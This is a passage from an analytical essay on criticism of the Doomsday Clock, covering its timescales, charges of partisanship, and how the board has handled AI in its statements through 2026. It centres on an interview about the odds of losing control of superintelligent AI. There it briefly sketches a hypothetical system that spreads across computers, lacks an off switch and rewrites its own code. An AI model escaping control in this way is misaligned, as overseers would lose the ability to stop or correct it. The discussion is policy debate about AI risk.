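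The journalist at Scientific American had made the same point about time. A nuclear war could be over within hours, but even in the worst case Greenland's ice would take a century or more to melt and raise the sea by 20 feet. One minute on the Clock could therefore represent "anything from a day to a hundred years". Pinker objects to long lists of threats for another reason. He considers nuclear war and climate change real and unsolved, and fears that adding exotic scenarios will make people take those two less seriously.

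Holz concedes much of this. Shapira put the chance that climate change would directly kill half of humanity by 2050 at about 1 percent, against 20 percent for nuclear war. Holz agreed that there was a gap and said that climate change by itself is not on the level of a full nuclear war over the coming decades. He called climate change a grave concern "of a different nature".

Holz keeps climate change on the Clock because he considers it a threat multiplier, something that makes other dangers more likely or harder to manage. As farmland and clean water become scarce, tens or hundreds of millions of people may have to move. States may fight over what remains, and one of those wars could become nuclear. Holz doubts it is worth spending much time on whether to call the result a climate disaster or a nuclear one. He prefers to compare a world with climate change to one without it, and thinks all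 the other risks are significantly higher in the first. The failure of cooperation is also a threat multiplier in the invented example above. It destroys nothing directly, but the possibility that it happens adds almost 15 percentage points to the total.

This is a stronger case for including climate change than the Bulletin has usually made. Benedict wrote that nuclear weapons and climate change could each destroy civilization, and that asking which was worse was like arguing in a burning house about whether to die from smoke or a falling timber. In 2020 the board called both existential dangers and reserved "threat multiplier" for information warfare. Holz's personal argument does not depend on climate change ending civilization by itself within decades, although he thinks it could eventually become catastrophic if people keep burning fossil fuels.

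But recessions, bad leaders and many other things also weaken governments or make wars more likely. If a multiplier belongs on the Clock, the board needs some idea of how much it multiplies the risk, and Holz gave Shapira no figure for climate change. Separate dials for nuclear, climatic and biological dangers would address Krauss's complaint about timescales, but the Bulletin would lose its single headline number. Holz described that number as a constraint on the board, which has to send a clear message and does not "get to have a lot of nuance".

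Krauss preferred an icon with a fixed time, perhaps five minutes to midnight, as a permanent reminder of danger. The blogger replied that people would relax if the hand never moved. Holz's case for hope also depends on the hand being able to move back, which a fixed time would rule out.

### Whether scientists should judge policy

Krauss also objected to the board's claim to authority. Walt (2023) reported in *The ‘Doomsday Clock’ just moved 90 seconds to midnight* that Krauss called the Clock "unscientific" and said that policy questions now mattered more to its setting than scientific ones. He largely agreed with the board's recommendations, but argued that "atomic scientists" have no special authority on arms-control talks or carbon policy. He suggested that the Bulletin drop those words from its name and admit to being an advocacy organization. A columnist made the same point in The Dispatch's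 *Threat Level Midnight Forever*, joking that scientists can report that Godzilla is coming, but generals should have a say in how to stop him.

The board includes a retired general, a political scientist and a former governor, so it is better qualified to judge policy than its publisher's name suggests. The Clock has also long taken politics into account. In 1960 Rabinowitch moved the hand back five minutes, partly because the superpowers had avoided direct confrontation in regional conflicts. The hand went back another five minutes for a 1963 treaty that did not dismantle any warheads. The danger from a weapon has always depended on what governments do with it. Krauss is right, though, that a headline about "atomic scientists" gives a political judgment some of the prestige of physics.

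### The charge of partisanship

Conservative critics go further and say that the board's judgments favour one party. *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused the Bulletin of an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events". It argued that the Bulletin blamed the United States for instability while excusing Russia, which had broken several treaties and was developing new nuclear weapons. It also objected that the Bulletin cited Trump's lack of progress with North Korea in 2020, when the country had not tested a nuclear weapon for more than two years, but had not moved the hand in 2016, when North Korea tested two and Barack Obama was president.

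After the 2026 announcement, the sociologist Anne Hendershott repeated that comparison in *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (The American Spectator, 2026). She argued that the hand should have moved back because American strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by up to two years. She also objected to the board treating Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, as a danger.

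The North Korean comparison is weaker than it looks. North Korea's first test of 2016 came only weeks before that January's announcement, when the Iran agreement and the Paris climate accord were reasons to move the hand back. The second came in September, and the board moved the hand toward midnight at its next announcement. The Heritage article also gives the 2020 setting as two minutes, which was the previous setting. In 2015, with Obama in office, the board moved the hand two minutes toward midnight, more than all five moves under Trump put together.

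Hendershott's example is harder to dismiss. Bombing Iran's facilities may have delayed an Iranian weapon and risked a wider war, which was the board's concern. The board has to decide which effect matters more, and because it doesn't publish the weight it gives each one, it cannot show that politics had no part in the decision.

The best evidence for the charge comes from the Bulletin itself. Drollette (2017), in *Thanks to Trump, the Doomsday Clock Advances Toward Midnight*, reported an observation by Krauss and his colleague David Titley that the Bulletin had that January, for the first time, moved the Clock "largely because of the statements of a single person". Trump had been president for only a few days. Krauss and Titley defended the decision by arguing that a president's words matter, which is reasonable when other governments must guess whether he would use nuclear weapons. In 2018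 Krauss and Rosner again named Trump in defending another move. Two years later Krauss complained that the setting depended too much on "potentially reckless statements by world leaders".

Benedict had answered the charge in general terms, writing that keeping humanity alive "is not a political agenda" and that the board criticizes policies only because they increase the danger. She added that the hand had moved away from midnight almost as often as toward it, and as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones. The first claim was generous even in 2017, when the hand had moved toward midnight 14 times and away eight times. The second can be checked against the Bulletin's timeline. The table counts each move under the president in office when it was announced. It lists 1981 separately because that year's move came in January, as Jimmy Carter was handing over to Ronald Reagan.

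| President's party | Moves away from midnight | Moves toward midnight | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 6 (24 min) | 10 (10 min 25 s) | 13 min 35 s away |
| Democratic | 2 (6 min) | 8 (22 min 10 s) | 16 min 10 s toward |
| 1981 handover | 0 | 1 (3 min) | 3 min toward |

These totals mostly reflect the end of the Cold War under Reagan and George H. W. Bush, which accounts for 14 of the minutes gained. If they measured bias, the Bulletin would be biased towards Republicans. The count also combines Rabinowitch's decisions with those of the people who have set the Clock since his death, and today's board could be partisan even if he was not.

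The recent record looks different. Since 2017 the board has moved the hand at five of the six January announcements made while Trump was president, and at one of the four made under Joe Biden. One of the five, in 2025, came eight days into Trump's second term and mainly concerned the previous year. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, pointed out in *'Doomsday Clock' Will Remain Unchanged Under Biden* that the hand stayed put in 2022 after Russia put its nuclear forces on alert. The board moved it the following January, while Biden was still president. A partisan board would produce this pattern, but so would a fair one if Trump's policies were more dangerous. Telling the two apart would require a measure of the danger that did not come from the board.

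The Bulletin's treatment of Reagan is more revealing than the totals. In its timeline, it blames him for abandoning arms control in 1981, then credits his leadership, with Mikhail Gorbachev's, for the missile treaty that led it to move the hand back in 1988. Reagan was still a Republican, but he had changed his policy. The Bulletin has also been consistent about missile defence. It welcomed the 1972 treaty restricting such systems, which a Republican president signed, and objected to Reagan's plans for space-based defences in 1984, long before Golden Dome. This record suggests that the Bulletin firmly believes in negotiated limits on weapons, which puts it at odds with any president who prefers to rely on military strength. Someone who thinks missile defences prevent war will disagree with the Clock whichever party is in power.

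## The dispute over AI's place in the Clock

The Bulletin has argued about missile defence for more than half a century but has discussed AI in its Clock statements for little more than a decade. Critics who want the Clock to cover only nuclear weapons would have to leave AI out. Liron Shapira thinks the board has left out the most important AI danger, that people will build a system they can't control.

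### From "killer robots" to chatbots

In its 2014 statement, *Five Minutes Is Too Close*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board listed "killer robots" among the emerging dangers. The next year's statement, *Three Minutes and Counting* (Eden, Rosner and colleagues, 2015), mentioned AI by name and noted that "prominent individuals" were worried about human command and control over the coming decades. It did not specify whether this meant officers losing control of weapons or humanity losing control of machines.

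For the next few years, the board worried about AI mostly in weapons. It singled out AI "for use in robotic weapons" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016). It went further in the Bulletin's *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), warning that without good governance the threats from autonomous machines could become existential within decades. It gave the example of a weapon that decides to kill without human input. The board cited fully autonomous weapons again in 2018, according to DW's *Scientists move 'Doomsday Clock' to 2 minutes to midnight*.

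Then ChatGPT and other large language models appeared, which learn from huge amounts of text to write new text. By January 2024 some respected experts were warning that further rapid progress could threaten humanity's existence. The board took up that warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024) and *Closer than ever* (2025). The table compares those two statements with the 2026 statement.

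| Question | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI be an existential threat? | "Highly contested" | "Highly speculative" for AI on its own, but the dangers will grow | Not discussed, though AI is on a list of "apocalyptic dangers" |
| How could AI cause physical harm? | Through a link to devices | Through a link to devices, or through human decisions | No general answer; examples include weapons and pathogens |
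| What if AI had a part in nuclear command? | The existential threat would come from the weapons, "not AI" | AI may enter systems that support decisions | Heavy dependence on AI could be a serious danger, even with a human deciding |
| What should governments do? | Agree on rules for particular fields, such as the military and biotechnology | The same | Negotiate guidelines on military AI; make AI-aided biological threats less likely |

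The mention of human decisions in 2025 was an important addition, because an AI system not connected to any machinery could still do harm by persuading or misleading its users. In 2026 the board dropped the sentence that mentioned them, along with its remark about speculation. It had described a public debate about AI's "possible existential risks" in 2025, but now wrote only of "potential risks".

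In 2026 the board wrote less about whether AI could end civilization, but it treated AI as a bigger problem. It had opened the 2025 statement with a general reference to emerging technologies. In the first paragraph of the 2026 statement, it put AI beside nuclear war and climate change, and two of its four proposals dealt with AI.

### The AI dangers in the 2026 statement

The board discussed military AI in most detail in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026). It considered AI relatively harmless in logistics and planning but worried about its use in decisions to fire weapons, above all nuclear ones. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision, although AI might be part of the systems that inform it. The board replied that relying too heavily on "black-box systems", whose workings users cannot inspect, could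 still be dangerous. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning would have little chance to check such a system's output.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described AI models that can design new, working biological viruses. The board thought the risk of misuse had grown over the past year because these tools have few safeguards and surprise favours an attacker. It also worried that disinformation, including fake videos, makes it harder for societies to deal with every other threat. It mentioned "lingering concerns" about the accuracy of language models and their tendency to "hallucinate", or present invented material as fact.

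In all these cases, somebody misuses an AI system or trusts one that makes mistakes. In its full statement, including the page on disruptive technologies, the board did not mention misalignment, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, or a loss of human control over AI. The passage on black-box systems comes closest, but the danger there is that people will depend on a machine they don't understand, whether or not it has aims of its own.

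The concern about hallucination has become outdated the fastest. By the end of 2026, companies were giving AI models long tasks with little supervision. As a system makes fewer mistakes, people have more reason to let it work unsupervised, and its aims matter more.

### Whether AI belongs on the Clock

Krauss's and Pinker's objections extend easily to AI's place on the Clock, though neither critic aimed at it in particular. AI is even harder than climate change to compare with nuclear war, because nobody knows when a catastrophe caused by AI might come or what it would look like. Doubts about AI could also lead people to take nuclear war less seriously, which is Pinker's worry about exotic threats.

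A sharper argument against listing AI separately draws on the board's own reasoning. In 2024 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists imagined connecting ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button and concluded that the existential threat would come from the weapons. By the same reasoning, a pathogen designed with AI is a biological threat. If AI can destroy civilization only through dangers already on the Clock, it doesn't need to be listed as another one.

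But the board departed from this reasoning in another passage of the 2024 announcement, quoted in Latin Times' *90 seconds to midnight*, where it warned that putting AI in control of nuclear weapons could pose "a direct existential threat". Both descriptions are reasonable, since the launch would need the weapons and the AI. Governments could prevent it by removing either one, and because keeping AI out of nuclear command is much easier than abolishing nuclear weapons, there is good reason to discuss AI even if the missiles would cause all the deaths.

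The board also recorded, without endorsing it, the view that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Nearly everything about AI in the 2026 statement concerns existing tools. That could satisfy someone who holds this view, but it is also why Shapira objected to the statement.

### Holz's estimate

Shapira, whose own estimate was about 50 percent, asked Holz how likely it was that people would lose control of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, by 2050. Holz said he would "probably end up in the ten percent range or twenty percent", with large uncertainties, and was open to a much higher figure. He noted that 24 years leave time for many generations of improvement. He also thought that people who had studied how AI might go wrong were "onto something", because some of the problems they predicted have begun to appear.

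This is Holz's own estimate, not the board's. Shapira later restated it as a 10 to 20 percent chance of everyone dying. Holz did not correct him, but he also said he was "more fuzzy" about what would happen once nobody could turn the system off, so his figure is better read as the chance of losing control, which might or might not end in catastrophe.

Even so, it is large beside his estimate for all causes, most likely 30 to 50 percent over about a century. If losing control always ended civilization, AI would account for a fifth to two-thirds of that total by 2050. If it did so half the time, the share would be a tenth to a third.

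Shapira called Holz's estimate "huge news" and told him that the public would never learn of it from the Clock. News coverage partly supports Shapira. The Journal's *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) listed the growing use of AI "without adequate controls" among the board's reasons. Its readers could learn that the board was worried about AI, but not that the board's chair saw a substantial chance of people losing control of it.

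### "Not yet convinced"

Shapira played Holz a February 2024 recording of Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president. Bronson said that many AI leaders were calling the technology an existential threat, and that the Bulletin listened because scientists alarmed by their own work were "very familiar" to it. But she said "we're not yet convinced that it's existential," or that AI was more than a tool people still controlled. She also said the board had debated the question, which supports Holz's claim that its members discuss loss of control.

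Shapira objected that someone who thinks in probabilities does not wait to be convinced of a danger before taking it seriously. A person can believe that AI will probably never escape control and still consider a 10 percent chance of escape intolerable. The Bulletin reported only that it was unconvinced, which did not tell the public how likely it thought the danger was.

Holz called this fair. He explained that the board had been weighing both AI as a threat multiplier and a single scenario in which a superintelligent system takes over. He said that history offers some basis for estimating the risk of nuclear war, while a "cloud of uncertainty" surrounds AI. He asked for understanding because the field was changing quickly and his own estimate would probably have been different five years earlier. He was sure Bronson would agree that there was some chance of a very bad outcome.

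This is a reasonable defence of what Bronson said in 2024. It doesn't explain why the board gave no judgment of the threat in 2026, after calling it speculative but growing in 2025.

### Whether Holz's replies answer Shapira

When Shapira said the Bulletin had never explicitly acknowledged misalignment, Holz replied that the board had discussed it. "We may not explicitly list it," he said, but it was one of the reasons the board called AI a growing concern. He guessed that the board would become more specific over the years. Then he asked Shapira to describe, from beginning to end, how things would go wrong.

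Shapira imagined a company, or even a lone researcher, building a system that could run for a long time without help and take over other computers. Its maker might forget to include an off switch. He compared this to the Morris worm, a program from the 1980s that spread across the early internet after its author made a coding error and could no longer stop it. A superintelligent system could also rewrite its own code, and nobody knows how to make sure each new version keeps the aims of the last. Holz agreed that all of this was a concern, and found it "terrifying" in a race where companies and countries treat any discussion of safety as a way to lose.

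Shapira replied that in that case the statement had paid too little attention to misalignment. Holz answered that the board had written about regulation and guardrails, and that "underneath that is definitely the alignment problem", along with questions such as whether a system has a kill switch. The text does not support him. The word "guardrails" occurs once in the full 2026 statement by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in a passage about people misusing AI to design biological threats. The board also criticized the Trump administration for revoking an order on AI safety, but did not explain what the order was meant to prevent. Holz partly conceded the point, adding that this was at least what he had in mind when he read the document. When Shapira pressed him, he said he would reread it.

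Holz's argument that a single number leaves little room for nuance is also weak here. It applies to the Clock's setting, but the board publishes a long statement with the number. The 2026 statement had space to mention an AI-generated video about imaginary "medbeds" that President Trump had shared, so the board could have added a sentence on misalignment.

Holz also said that the board treats its threats equally "because they're all equally a concern". But the board treated mirror life and AI differently. It explained step by step how a mirror organism could kill most living things, though nobody has yet made one, and gave no similar explanation for uncontrolled AI.

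The board could defend treating mirror life and AI differently. Its account of mirror life drew on a detailed assessment by 38 scientists from nine countries, who agreed that nobody should create such organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe, while AI experts remain divided. But that division did not stop the board from describing both sides in 2024. The board might also cite Holz's remark that it tries to look at what has happened over the past year and not to make predictions, but Holz himself told Shapira that early signs of misalignment had already appeared.

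Near the start of the interview, Holz had asked whether a nuclear war started by an AI system in the chain of command should count as a nuclear disaster or an AI disaster. The board's proposal for guidelines on AI in nuclear command addresses that danger directly, but such guidelines would do nothing about the system in Shapira's scenario, which spreads through ordinary computers. Holz accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe without nuclear weapons.

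Holz's best reply was that guardrails on AI will be very hard to agree on while the United States and China are in an arms race, which is why the board made the collapse of international cooperation its main message. That emphasis is justified, because countries will need to cooperate whether they fear misuse or misalignment, but readers still need to know what governments should agree on. To prevent misuse, governments can restrict who gets access to a dangerous system. If the system might escape control, they have to decide whether anyone should build it, even with good intentions.

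The board's need for consensus may explain the omission better than any of these replies. Its members may agree that AI needs regulation but disagree about superintelligence. At least one member besides Holz, the nuclear policy expert Jon Wolfsthal, takes the danger seriously. He praised Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as "a compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Holz said he basically agreed, and that the call for governments to act was "what we say in the statement". The board's call for action, however, was about military AI and biological threats.

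### Whether AI is in a league of its own

Shapira wanted AI to get more than a mention. He told Holz that it was in a separate category because superintelligence might be only a few years away and its effects would be irreversible. He thought humanity could probably survive for decades with nuclear weapons, at a risk of perhaps 1 percent a year. Holz, who considers nuclear war the more immediate danger, found that "very optimistic".

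Shapira expected people to innovate their way out of climate change, and Holz asked him, "why isn't that true for AI?" Shapira answered that innovation works when people can try something, fail and try again, but a failure with superintelligent AI might leave nobody able to try again. Holz thought the same argument applied to the climate, because the effects of emissions take decades to appear and nobody can quickly undo them.

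Shapira's argument is a strong reason to act before the danger is certain. It does not show that AI deserves more attention than nuclear weapons, since a civilization destroyed by nuclear war would not get a second attempt either. His ranking depends mostly on his higher estimate for AI and his lower one for nuclear war. Even if Holz rejects both estimates, he has no good reason to leave misalignment out of the statement.

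### A pause, and who should decide

Shapira argued that governments should pause development of the most advanced AI now, or at least prepare to do so. Holz said he would "have no problem with a pause" and thought it would probably be better for the world. But he doubted that a pause was the place "to put all our chips", because companies are investing enormous sums and relations between governments are poor.

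Holz compared the choice with an old argument about nuclear weapons. Almost everyone in that field wants to prevent nuclear war, but some work to abolish the weapons while others work for treaties that make them less dangerous. Abolitionists worry that such treaties make the weapons permanent. Holz doubted that anyone could abolish nuclear weapons within a year, and thought a pause on AI might be impossible for similar reasons. He wanted people to plan for continued development too, with regulation and major investment in safety research. He mentioned European rules and New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law that a former student from his lab had helped pass.

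Shapira replied that a pause would be hard to achieve, but that controlling a superintelligence after building it would be harder. Holz agreed with that too, and he supported preparing for a pause. Shapira had suggested that the preparations might include a central off switch. In 2026 the board proposed neither a pause nor preparations for one, so on this question too, Holz, its chair, goes well beyond the board's position.

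Holz thought many leaders of AI companies would admit the risks in private and had decided to accept them. But he doubted that the people "building the technologies", who have "the most to gain", should decide how much risk is acceptable for everyone else. Some of these leaders have said they would welcome regulation if it applied worldwide. Holz acknowledged that a global agreement would be difficult to reach and verify, but said governments should try anyway.

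One of those leaders, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published his own warning the day before the 2026 Clock announcement. He wrote in a 19,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. Bryan Walsh compared the two warnings in Vox's *Who do you believe about the end of the world?* (2026) and asked whether people should listen to "the prophets shouting outside the gates" or to "the high priest who also runs the temple".

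The Bulletin's founders do not fit either description, because they began their warnings from inside the Manhattan Project, which is why Holz finds the comparison with today's AI scientists so instructive. The present board is less closely involved with AI than the founders were with the bomb. The biographies in the Bulletin's 2026 statement include one AI researcher, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, and Holz told Shapira that he knew less about Yudkowsky's arguments than about other risks. Amodei knows far more about what his company is building, but he has a commercial interest in building it. The board has no such interest, so it is well placed to tell the public which of his warnings it believes. In 2026 it did not say whether it thought people could lose control of AI.
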